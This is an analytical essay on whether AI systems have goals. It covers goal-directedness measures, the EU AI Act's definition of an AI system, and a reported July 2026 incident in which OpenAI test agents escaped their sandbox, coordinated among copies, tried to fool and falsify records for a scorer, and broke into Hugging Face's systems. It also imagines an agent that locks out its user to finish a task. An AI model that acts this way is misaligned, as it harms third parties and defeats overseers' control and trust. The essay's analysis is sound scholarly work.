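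The paradox remains, however. A human householder equals or beats a thermostat on every dimension, so gradually lowering her scores still produces a series that leads from her to the thermostat. There are now many such series, since one might remove her foresight first and another her ability to control the boiler. A speaker with a fixed standard might stop saying "it has goals" after forty steps in one series and sixty in the other. They would keep saying it to the end of either series only if they relied on the tolerance premise.

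Researchers also disagree about which dimensions to use. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) includes generality and goal complexity in its profiles of AI systems. It reasonably gives AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, a lower level for goal complexity than ChatGPT-3.5, because AlphaGo mainly pursues one thing, winning. A ranking by persistence would probably reverse the order, because AlphaGo pursues its one aim against a determined opponent, whereas ChatGPT-3.5 answers whatever somebody asks.

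### Whether a measurement can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Much of their case concerns the mouse, which may want cheese in general, this piece of cheese, or an end to its hunger. The same run across the grid fits all three, so researchers have to choose one description before they can calculate a score. If a second mouse is after the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

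Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem. Different systems can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, and a mouse can search for cheese while representing it only as something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task the network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that a score reveals only the relation between a system and the framework someone uses to model it.

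Some of these difficulties are less serious than they look, because further experiments can often separate two descriptions of a goal. If the mouse ignores a fresh piece of cheese and keeps searching for the old one, it wanted that particular piece. Rajcic and Søgaard compare the mouse to a language model that blocks an administrator's access to its server. It matters a great deal whether such a model is keeping out one administrator or anybody who might change it, but a second administrator can test this by trying to log in.

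The example of the two mice shows that a calculation can be too long to carry out. That doesn't make the thing being calculated unreal. A leaf in a gale still lands somewhere, even if it's hard to predict where. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

Their classifier compared the raw weights of many separate networks, whereas Sen Sharma and colleagues examined the activity of one network, a Qwen model, while it worked. The classifier's failure therefore doesn't rule out success in the Qwen experiment. It does support the point about different mechanisms, because researchers can't use the 122 heads in the Qwen model to work out where to look in another model.

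Every measurement of goal-directedness still requires prior choices. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defends a similar claim and sets out the choices. Researchers have to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables to consider when asking what caused an action, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. For example, unless researchers adopt some principle that excludes trivial goals, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the "goal" of doing so.

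Abel and colleagues call a set of these choices a reference frame. The term comes from physics, which suggests the best reply to anyone who thinks that depending on such choices makes the word "goal" empty. If a woman walks at 5 kilometres an hour towards the front of a train travelling at 100, she is moving at 105 relative to the platform. Her speed depends on the frame, but "fast" still has a meaning, and once the frame is chosen, her speed isn't a matter of opinion. The same is true of the mice. Once researchers have chosen the cheese as the possible goal and the direction of travel as the decision, the mouse that errs a fifth of the time scores 0.19 and the faultless one scores 0.69, whoever does the calculation. The framework is the same for both, so the difference must come from the mice. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score reveals a relation between a system and a framework,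 but it also provides information about the system.

The comparison with speed isn't perfect, because physicists have an exact rule for converting a speed from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues haven't yet defined their frames mathematically. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong if it means that no choice is better than another. On one possible frame, a rock has the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. That goal predicts nothing that the rock's weight and hardness don't already predict, so the frame is a poor one for predicting what the rock will do. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest predictive power as one way to choose a frame.

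Rajcic and Søgaard are open to the measures having practical value, and they don't claim that talk of goals is meaningless. They ask researchers to state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. They would prefer to monitor safety by watching how agents behave in realistic simulations. That is sensible, although somebody still has to decide which behaviour to count.

### What a score settles

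Once the goal, setting and formula are fixed, a score can settle comparisons without a cut-off for what counts as goal-directed. It can show that one model uses its abilities more fully than another, or that a new version rebuilds a fallen tower more often than the old one did.

A score can't determine where having goals begins. If a company's three latest models score 0.41, 0.52 and 0.67, someone still has to decide which of these scores is enough for "has goals", and calculating more decimal places won't help. Nor does a score of 0.5 mean that "this model has goals" is half true. A woman who is 1.95 metres tall is far shorter than the tallest person ever, but it is completely true that she is tall.

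Deciding which score matters for danger is harder. Everitt and colleagues measure how hard a model works towards the goal in its instructions, and they note that it may also have aims from its training, such as keeping its answers short. A low score can therefore mean that a model isn't trying very hard or that it is trying to do something else. A high score isn't simply good or bad either, because many moral rules limit how far people may go in pursuing their goals, as in Everitt and colleagues' example that making money is good, but not by fraud.

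Dung thinks minimal goal-directedness is necessary for an AI system to seek power, and that autonomy, efficacy and planning all add to the danger. He thinks a system that scores low on autonomy or efficacy could still be dangerous, since people could use it to harm others, or it could deceive them into acting on its behalf. If he is right, a single score for goal-directedness leaves out much of what anyone assessing the risk needs to know. Even a score that combined all the relevant dimensions would leave open how high it must be for a system to count as dangerous.

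The pessimist's argument also concerns a particular kind of obstacle, a person who wants the system to stop. None of these experiments included such a person, but the one with the falling tower would need only a small change to do so. Rebuilding the tower after it falls shows persistence, but it would be a reason to worry if the experimenter had just asked the model to leave the blocks on the floor.

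## A legal line across a continuum: the EU definition of an AI system

Regulators need a cutoff, unlike researchers, who can leave open how high a score must be to count as having goals. An official has to decide whether the law covers a particular piece of software, and can't answer "to degree 0.5". The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that places duties on people who supply or use AI, requires officials to divide all software into AI systems and everything else, using words about as vague as "goal".

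### The wording in force

Article 3(1), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The system must be designed to run with "varying levels of autonomy" and must work for "explicit or implicit objectives". It may adapt after release but doesn't have to. The article sets no minimum level of autonomy and doesn't define an objective.

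This was still the wording in December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, but its only changes to Article 3 were to revise the definition of "safety component" and add two definitions of smaller companies.

### How the Commission reads it

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) is the main guide to these words. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

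The Commission sets a low standard for autonomy. It excludes systems that work only under full manual control, but a system that needs manual input can still qualify if it then produces an output by itself. For example, a program that suggests a diagnosis after a nurse enters the symptoms meets the standard, while a typewriter doesn't because someone has to choose every letter.

The standard for objectives is low too. A developer encodes an explicit objective directly, for example as a function for the system to minimise. An implicit objective is unstated, but people can deduce it from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions, and it may come from the training data. Soares also identifies wants from behaviour, but unlike the Commission, he requires the system to reach its outcome despite obstacles.

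The Commission distinguishes these objectives from a system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider has in mind. An office assistant's objective might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with its work. The two can differ, so the definition can cover a system that aims at something other than what its provider wanted. It doesn't follow that the system has purposes of its own in Shea's sense.

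Since so much software meets both of these standards, most of the sorting depends on the word "infers". A system usually meets this condition if its builders used machine learning, or if it reasons from knowledge that experts have encoded. The Commission places four kinds of software outside the definition:

- programs that speed up established calculations, such as a learned shortcut for simulating clouds in a weather model
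- basic data processing, such as database searches, sales charts and ordinary spreadsheets
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches through moves and evaluates positions by fixed rules
- simple predictors, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.

The EU definition doesn't separate systems by how goal-directed they are. It excludes the chess program, which meets Soares's test to some extent, but includes a learned spam filter, which only labels each message and doesn't try anything else when it gets one wrong.

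The Commission says that no complete list is possible and that nobody should apply the definition mechanically. When software matches none of the Commission's examples, officials have to look at how that system is built and what it does. As a rough clue, the Commission says that long-established use may indicate basic data processing.

### Three systems

The table applies the definition to three systems: a spreadsheet formula that adds sales tax to a price, a spam filter that learned from labelled emails, and a language model agent that books business trips.

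| Element | Formula | Spam filter | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some autonomy | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Adapts after release (optional) | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| Objective | Implicit at most | Explicit: few sorting errors | Explicit and perhaps implicit |
| Infers how to generate outputs | No | Usually | Yes |
| Outputs that can influence surroundings | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
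| Verdict | Outside | Inside, but nearest the border | Inside |

It is debatable whether the formula is autonomous, because it calculates the total by itself but follows a rule that a person wrote in full. Either way, it isn't an AI system under the definition, because it only applies that rule and doesn't infer anything.

The booking agent, by contrast, is almost certainly an AI system. Its underlying model learned from data to predict text, a method the Commission lists as a machine learning technique, and the agent chooses flights and pays for them without anyone approving each step. The law doesn't define "AI agent", but ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that the Commission has confirmed that agents can qualify as AI systems. The Commission calls its thinking about how to regulate agents preliminary, so there is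 some doubt about which further duties apply to the booking agent.

### The filter near the border

The Commission uses a learned spam filter as an example of an AI system, but the verdict is less certain for a very simple one. Suppose an engineer chooses two clues, whether an email contains the word "prize" and whether the sender is new. She uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to turn them into a probability:

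P(spam) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −3 + 2 × prize + 1.5 × new sender

Each clue counts as 1 if present and 0 if not. An email with both has a 62% probability of being spam, and an email with neither has a 5% probability. The engineer chose the clues and the form of the equation, and the computer found the numbers −3, 2 and 1.5 by fitting them to the labelled emails.

This filter did learn from data. But the Commission also excludes systems whose performance a basic statistical learning rule can achieve. In its passage on established methods, it mentions logistic regression and says that the excluded models can infer but don't go beyond basic data processing. Poretschkin and Tabea Naeven point out in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) that this is confusing, because the Act's preamble says that the capacity to infer does go beyond basic data processing.

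Poretschkin and Naeven propose five levels of inference. At level 0, people fix the whole rule. At level 1, data determine the numbers in a formula that people chose, as in the engineer's filter. At level 2, data also determine which options are used from a list that people made, for example the most useful clues among five thousand candidate words. At level 3, data determine the structure of the rule, as in a decision tree. At level 4, which includes neural networks, data also determine the features the system uses. Poretschkin and Naeven conclude that level 0 is outside the definition, levels 3 and 4 are inside, and levels 1 and 2 are unclear.

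They then built two credit scorecards from records of 150,000 borrowers. The first is at level 3 because a decision tree divided borrowers into groups and an automatic procedure chose which facts to use. The second is at level 1 because people made those choices and regression only set the weights. Late payments affect the score almost identically on both. A borrower who has never been 30 to 59 days late gets 8 points on either scorecard. A borrower loses 13 points on the first and 14 on the second for one such delay, and 28 and 29 for two or more. Given one borrower who later defaulted and one who didn't, either scorecard ranks the pair correctly about 85% of the time.

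So the first scorecard is an AI system and the second may not be, although a rejected customer would hardly notice the difference. Similarly, if the engineer had typed −3, 2 and 1.5 into the spam filter from her own experience, it would sort every email the same way, but it would be at level 0 and the law presumably wouldn't cover it.

### Purpose, examples and someone to decide

In 2014, Scotland cut its drink-driving limit from 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood to 50, while England kept the limit of 80. The change made it illegal to drive in Scotland with 60 milligrams, but it did not make a driver at that level any more drunk. Such a limit is a stipulated cut-off, which legislators choose rather than discover. They can defend it by showing that it serves its purpose, here to keep dangerous drivers off the road without banning people who have consumed very little alcohol.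 Philosophers would call both limits admissible precisifications, or acceptable ways of making a vague term precise.

The EU's definition contains no such number, but legislators have adjusted its scope in a similar way. According to Poretschkin and Naeven, the first draft of the Act listed techniques that included general statistical methods. Critics objected that this would cover a lot of conventional software, and the final version has no list.

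Another example is the 2026 change to the definition of "safety component", a term that helps determine which AI systems are high-risk and so must meet strict requirements. The European Parliament and Council thought the old definition risked making more systems high-risk than the dangers justified. They specified that a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A program that stops lift doors closing on somebody's hand would qualify, but one that only shortens the wait for the lift would not, unless its failure could endanger somebody.

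People who apply the definition also need examples. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) describes how 78 employees of one large company used a web tool to classify AI systems under the Act. The researchers watched the first 11, who often struggled to tell whether their system met the definition. The other 67 worked alone and opened definitions and examples more often than any other help. Only 9% looked up an expert's contact details. The study took place before the Commission published its guidelines, which now give examples on both sides of the line. Someone with a new payroll macro can see that it is much more like the excluded spreadsheets than like the included image classifiers.

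Examples don't cover every case near the border, so somebody has to decide the rest. According to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the EU's AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor have shared enforcement of the Act's bans and transparency rules since August 2026. They can decide on a system even if philosophers would call it a borderline case, and the Court of Justice gives the final interpretation of the Act.

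The Court may not rule on the definition for some time. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, found two cases that invoke the Act, both about Article 86, which concerns explanations of automated decisions. One began as a dispute over a Bulgarian mobile phone contract. The Official Journal's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists the 17 questions the Bulgarian court referred, and none is about what counts as an AI system.

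### Arbitrary or uncertain

Critics call the boundary arbitrary, and the two scorecards are good evidence for this, since they behave almost identically and may still have different legal status. But any line across a continuum will separate some nearly identical cases, and moving it only changes which ones. The better question is whether the definition serves the law's purpose. A rule that a machine derived from data may contain patterns that nobody chose or checked, which is a reason to supervise it even when a handwritten rule gives the same results. This reason is fairly weak for the two scorecards, since people can read every number in both, and much stronger for a neural network with billions of parameters.

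The complaint that the boundary is uncertain is harder to answer. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), a paper on the safety of automated driving, calls the definition "extremely broad and partially blurry" and argues that any sufficiently complex rule-based system could count as AI. The European Commission published the guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. In November, ECB Banking Supervision, which oversees the euro area's largest banks, still reported "no clarity yet" on whether logistic regression was AI under the Act. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) repeat that the Act doesn't cover every software application and refer readers back to the 2025 guidelines.

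Some of this uncertainty comes from poor drafting rather than vagueness. For example, the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something an AI system, but excludes a chess program that works by searching. It could fix this by explaining the difference. Even careful drafting would leave some borderline cases, partly because legislators wanted a definition flexible enough for technology that doesn't exist yet.

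The Commission's best reply is that the definition is only the first test. The Act imposes no duties for most AI systems, because its requirements depend mainly on what people use a system for. An office that wrongly classifies its spam filter will probably suffer no consequences. A bank has more at stake, because the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, and a scorecard at level 1 may or may not have to meet the requirements. The bank can remove most of the legal risk by complying anyway, but that costs money. Uncertainty about the scorecard doesn't make the formula or the booking agent any harder to classify.

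### A low bar for objectives

The legal definition gives little support to either side in the dispute over whether AI has goals. The spam filter has an explicit objective in the legal sense, but it does not resist being deleted. A pessimist who argued that AI systems will resist interference with their objectives because they have objectives under EU law would be shifting the standard for what counts as having an objective.

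The definition sets a minimum, and a system can go far beyond it. An optimist would therefore make a similar mistake by arguing that an agent's objectives are nothing to worry about because a legal objective can be as trivial as reducing sorting errors. Software that falls outside the definition can also do harm. For example, a trading program that follows only handwritten rules can lose large sums of money before anyone stops it.

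Suppose the booking agent's user tells it to cancel everything. One version of the agent stops at once, while another changes her password so it can finish booking the trip. Both are AI systems under Article 3(1) for the same reasons.

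## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: rival descriptions of one event

In July 2026 some AI agents went well beyond what their developer had authorised, and people have argued since about whether they had a goal in doing so. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it didn't intend to release. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on these models escaped their closed test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that they also broke into OpenAI's own systems.

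Hardly anyone disputes these facts, but people describe them very differently. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists two days after OpenAI's announcement, Sherman (2026) wrote that two models had "gone rogue". In September the Bulletin ran an article whose title attributed the incident to human decisions instead of rogue AI. Others said that the models had merely carried out a task, or that the agents had wanted to do well on a test.

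### What the agents were after

The fullest evidence about motives is in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of what the agents had done and written.

Each agent had a task from a test called ExploitGym. It had to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, by exploiting one specified weakness in a program. Under the instructions, an agent that used any other approach would fail. Many of the tasks were probably impossible on those terms, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model.

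Some agents with impossible tasks discovered that they could leave messages for each other, and about 1,200 eventually took part. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without using the specified weaknesses. They could have submitted these for full marks, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail anyone who had cheated, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined, grew out of this effort. The agents seem to have been more interested in how the scorer worked than in stealing answers.

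The two motives overlapped. METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 hoped to find a solution or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents or strengthening the group.

These counts are rough because METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records and didn't have time to check its sorting carefully. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The agents' actions are therefore better evidence than a summary of their reasons. For example, it would be very odd for an agent to have the right answer and not submit it unless it expected to be caught.

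### "Just completing a task"

A week after the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task. This was a reasonable guess in July, but METR's August report contradicts the first claim. One agent wrote that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and METR found that agents often recognised that what they were doing was unintended. A few limited what they did for ethical reasons and one refused to take part, but most carried on.

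Buckley, one of the experts interviewed by Live Science, compared the models to a dog sent to fetch a ball by someone who has left the garden gate open. If the easiest ball to find is in the park, the dog will go there, and nobody would say it had gone rogue. Buckley's point is that the models had no agenda of their own. But a dog looking for a ball has a goal if anything does, so the comparison supports the claim that the agents had one too. The comparison is also too kind to the agents. Their instructions ruled out other approaches, so they were more like a dog that is told to stay in the garden and goes to the park anyway.

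Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts that in some sense the AI was only doing what OpenAI had told it to, but still describes the event as a misaligned AI going rogue. The essay assumes that nobody had told the model not to hack other companies. According to METR, OpenAI had at least told the agents to use one method and no other, which makes the essay's case somewhat stronger.

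"Completing a task" also leaves out what the agents did for each other. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, so that others could learn how to cheat. One had a large budget left and hesitated before agreeing to end its run. It believed the scorer would disqualify it and reasoned that its prospects might already be close to nothing, so it was giving up less than it seems. But other agents set up signals that could help the group only after their own runs had ended, and one of them called this altruistic.

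Nobody had asked the copies of the model to cooperate. OpenAI thinks they picked up the habit in training, where models work together through an official tool, and that it spread to situations where the tool was switched off. This bears on the dispute between Krier and the AI Futures Project because copies with unrelated tasks did start helping each other, though they did it to pass a test and not to stop anyone from retraining them.

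Boudry makes a better case for the view that the agents had no aims of their own. He says the agent behind the attack didn't care about its own existence apart from the task, and that there is no evidence that it resisted shutdown. The volunteers support his view, since an agent with a strong drive to survive would be unlikely to agree to an experiment that might end its run. The behaviour of one agent that coordinated hundreds of others also supports it. That agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the test. It seems to have lost interest in the attack when other agents found no connection, although its record ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of time.

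Boudry adds that when Hugging Face's security team intervened, "that was the end of it". The intervention ended the intrusion at Hugging Face, but agents went on attacking OpenAI's own systems until about 19 July. Hugging Face also locked the agents out, which is different from telling them to stop. Most of the leading agents had stopped running before Hugging Face acted, probably because some outside process ended their runs, so nobody found out how they would have responded to an order.

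### Human decisions

The third description attributes the intrusion to OpenAI's decisions. *Models Don't Go Rogue*, an essay by Eryk Salvaggio from Cybernetic Forests, argues that "rogue" is the wrong word because OpenAI had turned off the models' safety mechanisms for the test, set them impossible tasks with no way to quit, and left them an indirect route to the internet. Salvaggio adds that OpenAI didn't monitor the run.

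That last charge is slightly too strong. According to OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it, which is arguably worse than not looking. Researchers who spoke to Scientific American before the full reports came out also faulted the set-up. One of them, Casper, said it was apparently "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored".

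Salvaggio (2026) extended the argument in September in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*. He starts from Dennett's distinction between the intentional stance and the design stance, which predicts what a system will do from what people designed it to do. He finds the intentional stance useful and says he often asks what a model is trying to do. He uses "radical intentionalist" for someone who insists that the intentional stance offers the only explanation worth pursuing and that the design stance no longer works.

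He objects that this moves accountability from the machine's designers to the machine itself, and encourages governments to regulate the product and leave the company alone. He also thinks that language misleads us, because whenever we read fluent text, we infer a speaker and invent a mind for it. And he finds it strange for designers to give up on explaining their product by its design. He says that if AI systems are "grown, not built", that is because people are refusing to build them.

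Several others share the worry about accountability. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, says that talk of the models' intent conveniently lets the company absolve itself while making its products look powerful. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) argues that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, thinks that describing the agents in human terms shields OpenAI's blunders from scrutiny.

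They are right that a company can blame its machine to avoid responsibility. That is a reason to watch how people use a description, but it doesn't show that the description is false. A farmer who leaves a gate open usually has to pay for the damage his bull does in the next field. He can't avoid paying by explaining that the bull was after the neighbour's cows. If he already knew what the bull was like, the explanation counts against him.

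The same goes for OpenAI, whose agents had looked for ways round their restrictions in May and June. The better the evidence that they would pursue a passing score by any route, the less excuse OpenAI had for letting the test continue. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

"Humans were responsible" and "the agents pursued a goal" are therefore compatible, and in this case the second helps to support the first. They seem to conflict because people talk as if an event could have only one cause. The agents wouldn't have reached Hugging Face if they had been properly isolated, or if they had given up when their tasks proved impossible, as a program does when it prints an error message. Cochrane's view that an agent's sub-goals mean nothing apart from human aims doesn't change this, because the agents behaved as they did wherever the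 aims came from.

The radical view Salvaggio attacks does not appear in OpenAI's report. The report says that training had rewarded models for cheating, such as finding a way to copy a hidden piece of software they were supposed to recreate, and that such cheating became more common as training went on. This is an explanation from design, even though the report also speaks of the agents' goals.

Salvaggio's main example is Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who said the models attacked Hugging Face as part of a general strategy to understand how they would be graded. Salvaggio objects that Coxon describes the model as an independent actor and doesn't ask how commercial pressure shaped it. That may be a fair complaint about what Coxon left out, but his account of the motive is very close to what METR found.

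### Millière's middle position

Raphaël Millière, a University of Oxford researcher who studies whether AI systems understand and reason or simply mimic human language, takes a position between these camps. He holds that talk of beliefs and goals summarises the agents' behaviour briefly and yields counterfactuals people can test, such as whether the agents would have stopped if they had known the truth about the grader.

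The agents had the flags but didn't hand them in. They warned newcomers not to look at the flags, called those who had seen them "poisoned", tried to falsify the records of their own work, and searched another company's servers for information about the scorer. Someone could list these facts separately, along with tens of thousands of messages, or compress them by saying that the agents wanted to pass and believed the scorer would check how they had got the flag. We can work out most of the list from that description alone.

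We would have trouble predicting what the agents did from their design alone. Somebody who knew that the scorer didn't check for cheating, and that training had rewarded passing scores, would predict that the agents would hand in the flags within hours and finish. To predict correctly, that person would also have to consider what the agents had read about the scorer and how they had interpreted it, which is very close to attributing a belief to them.

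Sean Goedecke similarly argues that treating AI systems as human-like predicts their behaviour much better than treating them as "stochastic parrots", programs that repeat patterns in text, although he thinks both explanations fit the facts. Millière's position also resembles Dennett's. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* summarises Dennett's view as saying that there is no observer-independent fact about whether something is an agent, but there is an objective fact about how well the intentional stance models its behaviour for a given observer.

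The design stance explains at least one behavior better than the intentional stance does. A careful human cheat who thought an examiner would read everything would hide his reasoning as well as his actions. The agents put a lot of work into disguising their actions but showed little interest in altering their recorded reasoning, where they often said outright that they were cheating. METR isn't sure why, but one possibility it mentions is that the agents may have learned not to worry about anyone grading their reasoning, because OpenAI avoids training models on it. Nobody would guess this from the agents' beliefs and goals without knowing how OpenAI had trained them. Salvaggio is right that the two stances work best together.

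Cheung similarly warns against comparing the agents too closely to people. A person wouldn't go to such lengths for a stupid test, so someone who imagined a person in the agents' place would have predicted no attack.

Researchers could test Millière's counterfactual by giving agents the same impossible tasks in a properly sealed environment, with imitation servers outside it to attack. One group would get the original instructions. A second would also be told that the scorer checks only the flag. A third would get an irrelevant sentence of the same length, in case any change to the wording affects the result. Suppose that 60 out of 100 agents attacked in the first group, 3 in the second and 58 in the third. That would be strong evidence that the agents attacked to pass and would have stopped if they had known what the scorer checks. If about 60 attacked in all three groups, the agents would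 seem to want something else, such as access for its own sake.

Stopping the attack wouldn't mean the agents had become honest. They would presumably hand in flags they had obtained by cheating, and the test would record this as skill.

The experiment shows how a text generator responds to a different text, and a critic could say it shows only that. But the intentional description predicted which text would matter and in which direction. A result like this wouldn't show whether the agents feel anything, and Millière's test doesn't require it to.

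For now, nobody outside OpenAI can run the experiment on the unreleased model that about 95% of the agents in the attack used. METR was unable to query it, and OpenAI says that it has deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers can't use it either. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the other 5% used, is still available, but how Sol responds to the truth about a scorer might not show how the unreleased model would have responded.

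### Changing the test

The other descriptions also imply predictions about what would happen if OpenAI changed the test. The predictions in the table are reconstructions, and none of the commentators has endorsed them.

| Change | The agents wanted to pass | The models only carried out a task | Human decisions were the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents learn that the scorer checks only the flag | They hand it in and leave Hugging Face alone | Depends on what counts as the task | No prediction |
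| Every task is possible | Far fewer attacks | Far fewer attacks | Far fewer attacks |
| OpenAI blocks the known ways out | Agents look for others | Agents work inside the environment | Attacks fail if the blocking is competent |

There is already some evidence about the second change. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. With 198 unsolved tasks and 700 solved ones, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. All three descriptions predict such a difference, so it doesn't help us choose between them. It does count against the idea that the agents had a general wish to break into things, because agents with solvable tasks would then have been nearly as active.

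The third change happened by accident. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI shut down a system that agents had broken into, and it blocked the weak points it knew about. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to exchange messages and reach the internet. These were mostly new agents, so no single one had persisted, but the same behaviour came back after OpenAI tried to block it. That is evidence of wanting under the behavioural definition. It also fits the third description, since the blocking was inadequate.

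OpenAI later found, in a result the table omits, that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. So the set-up strongly influenced how the agents pursued whatever they were pursuing. People who blame human decisions can fairly say that different decisions would have prevented most of the trouble. But a hundredfold drop may not be enough when agents run in large numbers. If one in ten attacked under the original conditions, one in a thousand would attack under the new ones, or twenty out of 20,000. Even one could matter, since in July a single agent that found working passwords shared them with all the others.

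As far as the table shows, the first and third descriptions can both be true. The second can also be true if it means that the agents' aim came from the task OpenAI had set, but it is false if it means that they kept to their instructions.

### Who gains from a loose word

Rao describes a dispute in which the two extreme views are that the intrusion was an early outbreak of machine civilisation and that it was an ordinary security failure. Both are easier to defend while nobody defines "goal".

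Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* describes one of the more alarmed accounts, an essay in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presented the intrusion as a drama of three successive bot "civilizations". The agents did divide up work and leave notes for their successors. But Salvaggio points out that 1,200 agents are more or less one model run 1,200 times, so it is not surprising that they settled on similar ideas. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for some hours, and over 90% of them soon joined the attack. That agreement would be impressive among independent minds, but copies of one model may just be making the same mistake many times.

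Gowers is more careful, since he defines wants by outward behaviour. According to Cheung, he thinks this incident and similar ones prove "beyond all reasonable doubt" that AI systems can want things, in roughly the way people had feared. On his definition they certainly can want things, but whether they do so in the way people had feared depends on what the fear was. If people feared systems that ignore limits they understand and try to deceive whatever is checking them, the agents did both. There is much less evidence for the fear that systems would keep an aim of their own from one job to the next and defend it against the people in charge. METR found that the agents frequently reasoned about getting past automated checks but only rarely about hiding from humans.

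In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom calls the incident the clearest warning shot so far that AI is approaching catastrophically dangerous levels of agency and intelligence. That claim can hold even on the narrower evidence, because an incident can be a warning without showing that AI has already reached those levels. The claim would be stronger if he said which further step, such as resisting an order to stop, would count as reaching them.

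People who give reassuring descriptions deny that AI has goals in a demanding sense, and write as though this also ruled out goals in a modest sense. Live Science quotes Daniel Hulme, who runs an AI safety company, as saying that humans have intent and models don't. Dooms says the agents had no malicious intentions. Both may be right about conscious intent and malice, but the agents would have intruded on Hugging Face's systems either way. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, says that the agents weren't "cheating" or "hacking" but were following a logical pathway to an outside server after OpenAI had failed to restrict them properly. In the modest sense, having a goal means following a path to somewhere and finding another when the first is blocked. Higgins wrote this in October, after METR had published the agents' own remarks about how to trick the scorer.

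OpenAI's report uses "goal" in two senses. Its introduction says the agents attacked Hugging Face "in pursuit of their goal of solving the evaluation tasks", where the goal is something the agents were after. Later, among the causes, it mentions messages between models that made some of them "deviate from their goal", where the goal seems to be the job OpenAI had given them. An agent that breaks into another company's servers to get a passing score is pursuing its goal in the first sense and deviating from it in the second. The word is ambiguous here, not vague, and OpenAI could have avoided the ambiguity by writing "the task we had set them" in the second passage.
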